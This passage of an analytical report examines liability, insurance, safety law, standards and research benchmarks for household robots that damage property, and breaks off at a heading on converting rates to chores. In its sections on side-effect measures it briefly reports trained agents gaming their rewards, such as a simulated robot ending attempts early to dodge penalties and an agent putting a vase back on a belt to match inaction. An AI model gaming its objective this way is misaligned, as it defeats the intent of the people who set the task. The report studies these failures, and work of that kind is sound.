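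For household robots, the argument depends first on whether insurers can get data. YAS receives continuous data on the activity of 100 security robots that patrol properties in Hong Kong. A home insurer usually gets a form from the owner, while the maker keeps the logs and breakage reports. An insurer could demand those records, or the test results discussed in a later section, but a small home insurer has little influence over a large robot company. Families may also object to an insurer monitoring a camera-equipped robot in their kitchen.

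The premium also has to be large enough to affect what people buy. In the example above, a robot that was twice as dangerous would cost about $92 more a year to insure, or $460 over five years. That is roughly 2 percent of NEO's price, and many buyers would accept it for a robot that folds laundry better. The owner also can't improve the software that controls the robot, though a higher premium might persuade them to stop using the robot near taps.

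If 10,000 robots each added $92 a year to the maker's liability premium, the maker would save $920,000 a year by removing the extra risk. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve robots if the maker pays for it, although the premium will reflect only the losses for which the maker is liable.

Refusing cover can be more effective than raising its price. The founder of Deyi Robotics says that customers in Europe, Australia and elsewhere insist on insurance before they use its robots (quoted in An). An insurer can then set conditions, such as approved chargers, prompt updates or no unattended cooking. The home insurer Homeprotect already covers an electric bicycle as a bike only if its motor is rated at 250 watts or less and doesn't propel it faster than 15.5 miles per hour. It could set similar limits on a robot's speed or grip force, but these would do little to stop a robot from leaving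 a tap on.

None of this works well for cheap breakages. The robot in the section on American law does about $183 of damage over five years, $50 at a time. A robot that broke things ten times as often would cost its household about $1,825. With a $1,000 deductible per event, the insurer would pay nothing for either robot. It would probably never hear about the breakages, so it would have no reason to charge more for the clumsier robot.

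Lowering the deductible to zero would be wasteful if staff handled each claim by hand. At $150 in staff time per claim, insuring a $50 glass would cost $200 per breakage before any profit. Makers could pay small claims themselves for less, as the previous section suggested, if they used the robots' logs to approve claims automatically. A maker could insure that cost across all its robots, and the insurer would then have the breakage data and a reason to charge more for clumsy control software.

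## Safety rules and standards that apply before sale

Before selling a household robot in the European Union or the United States, a maker faces rules on electrical safety, software security and sometimes machinery. None of these rules appears to limit how many of the owner's belongings the robot may break. Some EU rules protect property in general terms, while the main American law covers only death, injury and illness.

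### Why a rule's purpose matters in court

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but only if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Suppose a robot lacks a legally required emergency stop button, and its owner can't stop it before its arm breaks a vase and injures a visitor. If the rule exists only to prevent injuries, the visitor can use the presumption, but the owner can't use it to claim for the vase. The court may still consider the missing button when it decides whether the robot was defective in the owner's case.

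American law makes a similar distinction. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement, breaking a safety regulation makes a product defective only with respect to the risks the regulation is meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the maker's favour, but a jury can still find a defect.

### Is a humanoid an appliance or a machine?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. A robot vacuum is clearly a household appliance. A robot mower probably isn't, because the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive treats garden equipment as machinery. A humanoid that folds laundry may or may not be a household appliance, because the Regulation doesn't define the term.

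The excluded products fall under laws that protect property more clearly. The Radio Equipment Directive covers practically anything with Wi-Fi, and its Article 3 requires makers to protect people, domestic animals and property. Article 3 also applies the safety objectives of the Low Voltage Directive at any voltage, so a robot with a low-voltage battery has to meet them too. One objective is to protect property against non-electrical dangers known from experience, which would seem to include a robot arm knocking over vases.

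The owner of the vase could therefore argue that a breach of this rule triggers the presumption of defect, but the rule is so general that proving a breach would be almost as hard as proving the defect directly. A maker can also rely on harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a product a presumption of compliance with the requirements they cover. The standards for appliances focus on electric shock, overheating and fire, so the rule is much more useful after a battery fire than after a breakage.

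The Machinery Regulation is less clear about property. Article 1 covers the protection of property "where appropriate", but Annex III, which contains the detailed requirements, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A maker could therefore complete the compulsory risk assessment and consider property damage only where it might hurt someone.

Some of the requirements would still protect belongings. A machine must not drop what it is holding if that could hurt someone, so a robot that safely carries knives will probably also carry plates safely. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Makers must also enable logs of safety software versions for five years and keep data on certain safety-related decisions for one year. These records exist only to show compliance when an authority asks, so a household whose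 robot broke a vase would need the Data Act or a court order to see any of them.

Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess a system if its safety functions depend on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear whether this includes a network that changes only when the maker sends an update. A maker can avoid the question by letting the learned policy move the arm while ordinary code stops the arm near people. That is sensible engineering, but no outside body then has to check the learned policy, which controls how close the arm passes to a vase.

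Classification also affects which liability law applies to an older robot. An update can bring an old robot under the new European liability rules if it is a "substantial modification". For machinery, the change must be one that the maker did not foresee or plan, and it must affect safety enough to require new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A maker's own planned updates will rarely meet that test, so an owner in Austria whose robot counts as machinery could still face the old €500 deduction after an update that lets the robot cook.

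### The AI Act after its postponement

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product duties only to "high-risk" systems. Broadly, an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. These duties would have applied from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to August 2, 2028. Duties for a separate group of uses, which does not include household chores but does include biometric identification and recruitment, were postponed to December 2, 2027.

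The amended definition of a safety component includes AI whose failure endangers the safety of "persons or property". A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, which is how a maker would describe a policy for clearing tables. The next paragraph restores AI whose failure would endanger "health and safety", but it doesn't mention property. If a policy endangered only belongings, the maker could reasonably argue that it isn't a safety component, and the owner could reasonably argue that it is. In most cases this dispute won't matter, because the law doesn't require an outside assessment of the robot either way.

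The Omnibus also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

The duty to report serious incidents is the requirement most relevant to property, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. If the Commission carries that definition over, the maker of a high-risk household machine would have to report a house fire even if nobody was hurt, but not minor damage such as a broken vase.

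Robots that remain directly under the AI Act may get a long grace period. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For a robot with a learned policy, the maker and the authorities may disagree about whether retraining counts as a significant change.

Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, makers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, adds that they must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. If researchers publish a practical way for robot arms to avoid objects that aren't part of their task, a maker that never considered it will find it harder to defend itself in court, which could eventually help the owner of a broken vase.

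### General product safety and cybersecurity

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, covers consumer products and risks that more specific laws leave out. It requires makers to consider a product's learning functions when they assess its safety. But it judges products by their risk to consumers' health and safety, so breaking its rules is unlikely to support a presumption that a robot is defective if the robot only broke a vase. Makers also have to report accidents, but the regulation defines these as events that cause death or serious harm to someone's health, which excludes a flood that ruins three floors of an apartment building but harms no one's health.

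The Cyber Resilience Act gives property more weight, because its definition of a significant cybersecurity risk includes the possibility of considerable material loss. Makers must already report actively exploited weaknesses. When the main requirements start on December 11, 2027, they will also have to assess cybersecurity risks before sale, ship products with secure default settings, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. If an intruder used a weakness that the Act prohibits to drive a robot into a glass cabinet, the cabinet's owner would have a good argument for the presumption. The Act doesn't address damage that a robot causes when no intruder is involved.

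### United States

American makers don't need a federal safety regulator's approval before selling a household robot. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set mandatory standards and ban products that pose an unreasonable risk of injury. It defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Ingold's *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the CPSC had not finalised a mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI.

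A company's main duty comes after sale. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if it has information reasonably suggesting that a defect could create a substantial product hazard, meaning a substantial risk of injury to the public. The CPSC gives companies 24 hours from obtaining reportable information and advises them to report when in doubt.

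Of the three invented losses, the battery fire is the clearest case for a report, because fires can kill people even if this one didn't. The flood is less certain because water on a floor may only damage property. But water dripping through a light fitting could electrocute somebody, so a cautious company would report a fault that repeatedly left taps running. A maker would probably not have to report a robot that knocks over vases unless it left a lot of broken glass around.

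If the agency finds a substantial product hazard, it can order the company to stop selling the robot, warn customers, and repair the robot, replace it or refund its price. These remedies don't pay for damage the robot has done to other property, such as a neighbour's ceiling.

A CPSC press release includes property damage in the more than $1 trillion that product incidents cost the country each year, but the agency can act only when a product poses a risk of injury.

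### China

Chinese law has a firmer basis for a rule on property damage. The Product Quality Law requires industrial products that may endanger people or property to meet the national or industry standards that protect them. The Standardization Law also lists protecting property among the reasons for mandatory national standards. Breaking such a standard can make a product defective (see the section on claims).

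At the end of February 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry released a national framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Its six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards and doesn't by itself require any robot to pass a test. As standards appear under it, the label "GB" will mark a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a voluntary one. A GB/T standard on careful handling would still be useful evidence for an owner, but a robot that failed to meet it would not automatically be defective.

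### What the technical standards test

Most technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a retailer requires them. Judging by their published scopes, none of the standards below includes a count of the unrelated objects a robot knocks over during a chore.

| Standard | Products | What it mainly checks | Nearest thing to a property test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60335-1 and 60335-2-2 | Household vacuum cleaners | Electric shock, overheating, fire, moving parts | Fire and overheating tests |
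| IEC 60335-2-107 | Robot lawnmowers | Blades, lifting and tilting, control of movement | Staying within the mowing area |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Fire, shock, stability, movement near people | Fire and stability tests |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Contact with people, stability, wrong autonomous decisions | Property is included "where appropriate" |
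| ISO 18646-2 and 18646-3 | Service robots | Performance in navigation and handling objects | Detecting and avoiding obstacles |
| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Industrial robots that balance actively | Safety of robots that can fall over | None for homes |

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the appliance standards. IEC 60335-1 is based on the principle that an appliance should not endanger people or its surroundings, even if the user is somewhat careless. But a maker shows compliance by passing the listed tests. A vacuum could pass them and still push an electric heater against a sofa, as in the Tokyo fires, because the tests don't cover what the vacuum does to the furniture.

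ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the closest fit for a robot like NEO. The 2014 edition mainly covers hazards to people, but its definition of the objects a robot should protect includes property. Makers should also consider harm from wrong autonomous decisions under the standard. A maker could use it to justify testing around vases, although it sets no maximum breakage rate.

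The revision has been slow. ISO put a draft to a vote from August to November 2024 (ISO, 2024) and registered the final text on July 24, 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase. Ingold describes the standard as updated in 2025, which probably refers to this final draft. The new edition will cover service robots in homes and businesses, and its public summary emphasises physical contact between robots and people. Another project, which ISO listed as a working draft in April 2026, would set safety requirements common to service and industrial robots.

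Robots that have to balance actively need separate treatment because switching them off can cause an accident. If a 30 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor loses power, it falls with about 235 joules of energy, roughly that of a 5 kg weight dropped from nearly 5 metres. An emergency stop that cuts the power could protect a person's finger but make the robot fall and break a glass table. The robot may need to crouch or sit down before the power is cut, which takes time and clear floor space. According to Ingold, ISO 25785-1 addresses this kind of robot only in industrial workplaces, where an employer can clear the area around it, which a family usually can't do at home.

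### What regulators have done so far

Most public action on household robots has concerned simpler machines, so it applies to robots that use learned policies only by analogy. None of the following measures concerned broken belongings. Japanese authorities published reports of the battery fires described earlier. In September 2025, two South Korean agencies reported that outsiders could access the photos or cameras of some of the six robot vacuums they examined. In 2024, the German city of Cologne banned robot mowers from running at night because they injure hedgehogs.

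Ingold reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has held forums on products with AI and acknowledges that products which learn after purchase are hard to test before sale. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Feldman said as the agency's acting chairman that it has enough authority over toys with AI, but he described that authority in terms of physical injury. Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements recalls and recent enforcement actions* reports that the agency's 2026 budget request would pay for 459 full-time employees, down from about 545 in 2024. With 16 percent fewer employees, the agency is unlikely to make property damage a priority.

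### Should there be a rule on property damage?

A specific rule would make claims much easier. If a law required robots to pass a test for careful handling, an EU owner could use a failed test to trigger the presumption of defect, without obtaining the old policy or hiring an expert to run it 200 times. A rule could also help people who never claim, because makers would have to pass the test whether or not anyone sued.

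The main objection to repeated testing is cost. In the example from the section on American law, a more careful policy costs $1 million to develop and prevents $1.46 million of damage by 10,000 robots over five years. If a full test takes 2,000 supervised chores at $100 each, the remaining $460,000 pays for only two tests in five years. A rule that required a new test after every monthly update would cost far more than the damage it prevented. With 100,000 robots, the same policy would leave $13.6 million, enough for a test every month. A rule could therefore exempt makers with small fleets from repeated testing at first, but still require them to test for fires and floods.

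A badly designed test could also reward the wrong robots. In 2018, the EU's General Court annulled the energy label rules for vacuum cleaners because the tests used empty dust containers, which didn't reflect normal use. A breakage test on a table with three plastic cups would be similarly unrealistic. A robot could also pass by avoiding every cluttered table, so the test would have to measure whether it finished the chore.

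A safety rule may also protect the maker more than the owner. Ingold proposes that companies that comply with a safety framework should be liable only for negligence, while others face strict liability. If the framework covered only injuries, a maker that complied would be liable only for negligence even when its robot broke an owner's vase. Compliance should reduce liability only for the kinds of loss that the framework addresses. Ingold's proposed incident reports have a similar gap, because they list injuries, near misses and unexpected behaviour but don't specifically mention property damage.

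A better first step would be to require companies to publish their robots' results on a standard test, without setting a pass mark. Buyers and insurers could then compare robots, and regulators could see what limit is realistic. The EU could probably start by asking its standards bodies for such a test under the Radio Equipment Directive, which already protects property. The CPSC would find it hard to require a test for property damage alone, so the United States would need a voluntary standard, a state law or an Act of Congress.

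## Measuring whether a robot leaves other things alone

A standard test for careful handling needs a rule for which changes in a room count against the robot. Researchers have proposed several, and they disagree on basic points, such as whether it matters that a vase slid three centimetres. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) proposes one of the simplest, which is that a robot should not move any object unrelated to its goal. It compares where objects are at the start and end of an attempt, so the robot may bump into a wall, or push a chair aside as long as it puts the chair back.

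### A penalty for moving things

Ni and colleagues trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. To discourage disturbance, they changed the reward at each step *t* to

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the ordinary reward for making progress with the task, and *d*ₜ is the total distance, in metres, of all objects except the target from their starting places. The number λ is the weight given to disturbance. It was set to 15, so the robot loses 1.5 points for pushing a vase 10 cm away and gains 1.5 for pushing it back.

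Over a whole attempt of *T* steps, the penalties add up to

$$\lambda\,[(d_0-d_1)+(d_1-d_2)+\dots+(d_{T-1}-d_T)] = \lambda\,(d_0-d_T) = -\lambda d_T$$

Every distance in between is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, and *d*₀ is zero because nothing has moved yet. The robot therefore loses points only for what is out of place at the end. This holds if a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. But in training, each step's reward counted 1 percent less than the one before, so a robot that pushed the vase at step 10 and returned it at step 30 would still lose about a quarter of a point.

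### The 2021 experiment

The robot had one arm and a depth camera. It had to find an object in a simulated room, pick it up and carry it to a given spot within 200 steps. The test used five rooms and a set of objects that were not part of its training. A success counted as free of disturbance if the other objects' displacements totaled less than about 1 cm. Each version in the table trained for 45 million steps, and the figures are averages of five runs.

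| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward throughout | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reward first, then the penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |

The robot in the first row improved on an earlier design that succeeded about 62 percent of the time. It performed well by the usual measure, but in more than half of its successes it left something else out of place.

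Penalising disturbance from the start failed because an untrained robot is clumsy. It loses points for almost anything it tries near other objects, long before it has learned to earn the reward for finishing. Ni and colleagues found that in the failed runs the robot picked up the target in 94 percent of attempts, collected the bonus for doing so, and ended the attempt about seven steps later, which reliably avoided further penalties. A robot that has first learned the whole task would lose the finishing reward by giving up, so it has an incentive to find a more careful route.

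Even the two-stage robot moved something in 42 percent of its successes (1 − 46.5/80.1). In about 5 percent of attempts, it moved an object and put it back, as the rule allows.

These numbers are out of date, because a small network controlled the robot in a 2021 simulator, and most current household policies learn mainly from recordings of people. But success without disturbance is still a useful measure, because a robot can't score well on it by standing still.

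### What displacement misses

The penalty per metre is the same whatever the object is and whether or not it breaks. A robot that slides a plastic bowl a metre along the worktop loses 15 points. If it topples a $200 vase that shatters where it stood, so that the vase's centre moves only 10 cm, it loses 1.5. If its arm presses the vase against a wall until the vase cracks, it may lose no points.

It also ignores the object the robot is carrying, so a dropped plate doesn't count as a disturbance if the task was to move the plate. A running tap doesn't move any objects, so the invented flood would score as a perfect attempt until the water moved something, as would leaving a hot pan on a plastic chopping board.

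Measuring displacement works better for the Tokyo and Kailua fires, because comparing positions would have detected the moved heaters and the fallen heat gun. But it would have counted moving a heater as no more serious than moving a stool, and it would have missed a heater that rotated in place to face a curtain.

### Older ideas about side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The example has since become standard in AI safety. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 for each step. The direct route takes 20 steps and earns 8 points, while a detour around the vase takes 26 steps and earns 7.4, so the robot knocks over the vase to gain 0.6 points. A 1-point penalty for breaking the vase would fix this, but nobody can write a penalty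 for every object in a home.

The paper therefore discusses a general penalty for changing the environment, and a problem with it. If the penalty compares the room with how it looked at the start, the robot is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Suppose the owner picks up a cup and drinks from it while the robot is working. The rule used by Ni and colleagues would penalize the robot for the missing cup and reward it for taking the cup back. This couldn't happen in their simulation, where nobody else was in the room, but it could in a kitchen. One alternative is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing.

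Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed this in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). Their penalty depends on which situations the robot can no longer bring about:

$$D=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(b,s)-R(x,s),\,0\big)$$

*S* is the set of possible situations, *x* is the actual one, *b* is the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the robot can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. Suppose a vase can be on the shelf, on the table, or broken, and the robot can reach all three situations from the first. If it moves the vase to the table, it can still reach all three, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 2/3. This is almost the reverse of the displacement measure, since it heavily penalizes cracking the vase in place but doesn't penalize moving it.

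Comparing with inaction can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome. The paper's remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing for that single step. This comparison misses the flood, because when the robot walks away from a running tap, standing still would leave the tap running too. Simulating what happens later would reveal the flood, but only at the moment the robot opens the tap, and the robot might then be penalized for rinsing the pan at all.

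Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the robot some extra goals that it never has to pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. For extra goals numbered *i*, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(x,a)-Q_i(x,\varnothing)\big|$$

where *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) is how well the robot could do on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the extra goals are to put the vase on the windowsill and to fill the kettle. If the robot waits, it could achieve them with values of 0.9 and 0.8. If it swings its elbow through the vase, the values are 0 and 0.8, so the penalty is 0.9. The goals needn't mention vases, because even random ones often worked in the authors' tests. The penalty also applies to improvements. Clearing a blocked doorway might raise the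 value of the first goal from 0.4 to 0.9 and cost the robot 0.5, although most owners would be pleased.

Both methods measure something closer to what an owner cares about than displacement does, but they are hard to use in a kitchen. The researchers tested them mainly in tiny grid worlds. Even the 10²⁰ worktop arrangements described in the first section are too many to check for reachability. The second method needs a good estimate of what the robot could achieve after every movement. Current work on household robots mostly uses cruder rules that a simulator or a person with a camera can check.

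### Tests on real robots

Searches for this research can mislead because "disturbance" often means a person disturbing the robot. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for someone who blocks the robot's path or moves the object it is about to grasp. Its safety score counts contact with that person, so the reported 81.3 percent is not evidence about whether a robot damages household objects.

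The most informative real-world trials so far are in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A Franka, a research arm on a table, had to retrieve an object from among crowded tableware, and a trial was unsafe if anything toppled or fell. The arm was controlled by π0.5, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0. It succeeded in 26 of 30 trials with one fixed arrangement, and none of the 30 was unsafe. In another 30 trials, 15 with a different-looking target and 15 with the objects in new places, it succeeded 27 times, but 14 of those successes and all three failures were unsafe.

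The robot's success rate rose slightly with the changes, so a buyer who looked only at success would have thought it coped well. Simulation would not have revealed the unsafe attempts either, because the same policy made none in the matching simulated scenes. Across twelve pairs of simulated and real tests, success rates rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.91), but the rates of unsafe attempts were practically unrelated (0.09). The second correlation could change with more data, because the real trials used one scene for each kind of task, the simulated scenes matched them only roughly, and the operator did the scoring. For now, a maker can't assume that a robot that knocks nothing over in simulation will knock nothing over on a real table.

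In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) tested whether better training data makes a real Franka robot arm safer. The robot had to put a cereal box on a shelf near fragile things and pour water near a laptop. One policy learned from ordinary simulated demonstrations, and the other from a set that excluded demonstrations that had caused simulated damage. In 20 attempts each, the first behaved unsafely in 75 percent and the second in 15 percent, while both completed the task about equally often. However, both policies received the objects' positions directly instead of having to work them out from camera images, which made the job easier than it would be in a home.

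Two smaller tests also found unsafe behaviour. In a pilot for *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small hobby arm succeeded 26 times, but video showed that four of those successes were unsafe. In *RedVLA* (2026), researchers tried to provoke failures by placing cups in a Franka arm's path and a knife on the object it had to pick up. Over ten attempts per task, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over cups more than 80 percent of the time, although it had succeeded more than 90 percent of the time without these obstacles. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would knock over cups in normal use.

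All of these robots worked in laboratories. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for a product such as NEO.

### What simulated tests count

Simulations are less trustworthy about damage but can run thousands of attempts. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) sets 80 tasks in simulated kitchens, an office and a study, with between 6 and 15 other objects placed where the robot's arms would normally pass. It counts a collision if any of those objects moves more than 1 cm or turns more than about 6 degrees, or if the robot keeps pushing on furniture with a force above 10 newtons. The best of three policies, again π0.5, completed the task in 61 percent of cluttered attempts, and in 48 percent it did so without a collision. In about a fifth of its successes, then, the robot disturbed an object or pushed too hard on furniture.

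Most of the harm came from adding the first six objects, and nine more made little further difference. An ordinary table with a few things on it may be nearly as hard for the robot as a very crowded one. When Li and colleagues replaced simple instructions with chatty or indirect ones, the success rate fell by six to eight percentage points and collisions became somewhat more common.

Their results also expose a weakness in the success-without-disturbance measure, which gives every failed attempt a zero, whether the robot stops harmlessly or sweeps the table clear first. For chores that combine several skills, π0.5's collision rate rose from 19 to 32 percent, and all of the increase came from failed attempts. A maker should therefore also publish the share of all attempts, including failures, in which the robot disturbed something.

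Publishing only a safety rate is the opposite mistake. Peng and colleagues found that general-purpose models that had not been trained on the tasks looked safe in 78 to 83 percent of simulated attempts. But the models completed almost none of the tasks, and in at least half of the attempts that looked safe, they never touched a relevant object.

Fan and colleagues use a stricter limit of 5 mm for moving other objects, along with limits on force, on tilting or dropping what the robot holds, and on strain in the robot itself. In simulated kitchens, between 38 and 56 percent of successes broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. The most capable of the nine policies succeeded in 82 percent of attempts but did so within all the limits in only 50 percent. A robot can break a limit without damaging anything, so these figures are not breakage rates. In one task, taking something out of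 a drawer and putting it on the counter, every success by every policy broke a limit, which suggests that the limit or the task needs changing.

Mishaps are easier to miss in longer chores. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known set of simulated chores that are scored only on the final state of the room. In one example, a robot had to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It dropped the mixer, put it in the cabinet anyway, and left the door open. The usual score is three goals out of four, or 0.75. Rasouli and colleagues remove the credit for the dropped mixer, which leaves 0.50. They also penalise the robot if a supporting object, such as a chopping board, falls or shifts more than 10 cm. But they track only objects that belong to the task, so a vase not mentioned in the task description could fall without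 affecting the score.

### Breakage, heat and water

Some newer tests try to estimate damage itself. In *ManiPhysicsBench*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) test whether a robot crushes what it is holding. They collected published data on the strength of objects such as eggshells, fruit and paper cups, and calculated how hard a gripper could squeeze each object, at the point where the robot held it, without damaging it. In one set of simulated tasks, ten models successfully moved the more delicate objects in 48.3 percent of attempts, but did so without exceeding that limit in only 13.5 percent. Nine of the ten never moved an egg within the limit.

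The cause seems to be that many training recordings mark the gripper only as open or closed, so the policy learns to close it almost fully on both an egg and a walnut. Park and colleagues haven't yet checked their predictions by having a robot squeeze real objects, and their method leaves out drops and impacts, which are probably how most vases break.

Balaji and colleagues cover more kinds of damage with less precision. Every object in their simulator starts with 100 health points. At each moment it loses

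$$\Lambda \times \max(\text{load}-\text{threshold},\,0)$$

where the load can be a force, a temperature or an amount of water, and Λ sets how quickly the object suffers beyond its threshold. If a laptop tolerates 5 drops and Λ is 2, then 20 drops cost it 30 points. An attempt counts as safe only if every object keeps more than 95. One general-purpose model opened a microwave door in 92 percent of attempts but did so safely in only 4 percent. People set the thresholds by hand, so a different guess about how much force a door can take would change that result.

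The table applies the different rules to two mishaps.

| Test | What counts against the robot | Vase slides 3 cm | Egg cracks in the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Other objects end up about 1 cm or more out of place in total | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Li and colleagues | Another object moves over 1 cm or turns about 6 degrees, or the robot pushes hard on furniture | Counts | Doesn't count |
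| Fan and colleagues | Another object moves over 5 mm, or the robot exceeds limits on force, tilt and slipping | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Rasouli and colleagues | The robot drops or mishandles a task object, or shifts a supporting one over 10 cm | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Peng and colleagues | An object topples or falls; some tasks also forbid spills | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
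| Balaji and colleagues | An object loses 5 or more health points to force, heat or water | Usually doesn't count | Counts |
| Park and colleagues | The grip exceeds what the held object can take | Doesn't count | Counts |

A claim that a robot is "95 percent safe" therefore means little without the rule used to judge safety. None of these tests would reliably detect the flood either. Balaji and colleagues simulate water that touches nearby objects, but their attempts end long before a sink could overflow for two hours. A test for household robots could combine a position check, a count of broken or wet things, and a final check that taps and hobs are off. The position check is the easiest to do on a real table, because two photographs can show what moved.

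A person still has to review the photographs or video. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate this. It sorts recordings of household tasks into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, and trains models to recognise unsafe behaviour and when it begins. Training helped, but the models still had trouble with recordings of robots running learned policies, which are the ones a maker would need to check.

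### Training a robot to be careful

One inexpensive way to help robots complete tasks without collisions is to train them in cluttered rooms. Li and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 on equal numbers of demonstrations and tested them on 12 tasks. In cluttered scenes, the version trained only in tidy scenes completed tasks without a collision in 16 percent of attempts, compared with 38 percent for the version trained only in clutter. The clutter-trained version's success rate in tidy scenes was about five percentage points lower.

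A maker can also train the policy on pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, to favor the safe one. Fan and colleagues did this with 607 pairs. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The drop in success was small, but the tasks were simple simulated ones that the policy could already do well.

Penalties have become more promising since 2021. Balaji and colleagues subtracted simulated damage from the reward while a robot learned from scratch to put down a plate. The robot completed the task safely in over 80 percent of attempts, compared with almost none without the penalty. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that penalising from the start fails, but the task was probably easier to learn, and penalising only damage, rather than any movement of objects, lets a robot nudge things harmlessly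 while it learns.

Other methods make the robot much less useful. Park and colleagues retrained a model on recordings labeled with a suitable grip for each object. Among the robot's successful attempts, the share that left the object undamaged rose from 20 to 64 percent, but its overall success rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. The retrained model was also trained on less data than the original, so the new labels may not fully explain the drop. If an owner argued in court that careful training was an alternative design, the maker could cite a result like this in response.

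More safe demonstrations may not be enough to prevent unsafe behaviour. When Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on safe demonstrations, unsafe behaviour fell from 54 to 21 percent of the simulated attempts in which the robot touched a relevant object. But for putting things into a cabinet, 40 demonstrations per task were hardly better than 8. The researchers suspect that the robot needs examples of near misses and recoveries, which flawless demonstrations leave out.

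Stating the safety requirement in the instruction, in plain words, during both training and testing had mixed results. It raised π0.5's share of safe attempts from 61 to 74 percent for closing a jar before lifting it, but lowered the share from 70 to 62 percent for handling stacked objects. These figures again count only attempts in which the robot touched something relevant. An owner who tells the robot to mind the vase therefore can't rely on it to be more careful.

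## Deciding how much evidence is enough for release

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies test a robot policy on only 20 to 40 real attempts. That is far too few to justify selling a household robot. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of only 83.2 percent. At that rate, a robot doing 20 chores a day would average more than three daily failures.

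A maker should first decide how often it can tolerate each kind of loss, then work out how many trials would show that the robot stays below that rate. The number is large but achievable for cheap breakages. House fires would require too many trials, so the maker has to build limits into the robot and test those limits instead.

### How often is too often?

The rates below are a proposal and don't come from any law or standard.

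| Loss | Proposed maximum | Average cost per robot-year at that rate | Loss-free record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 breakage | 1 per robot-year | $50 | 3 robot-years |
| $6,000 flood | 1 per 1,000 robot-years | $6 | 3,000 robot-years |
| $760,000 house fire | 1 per 10,000 robot-years | $76 | 30,000 robot-years |

The fire rate is a tenth of the rough estimate for the recalled Eufy batteries, but 100,000 robots at that rate would still start ten house fires a year, and fires can also kill people. A maker that expects to sell that many robots should aim for one fire per 100,000 robot-years.

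### From a rate to a number of chores

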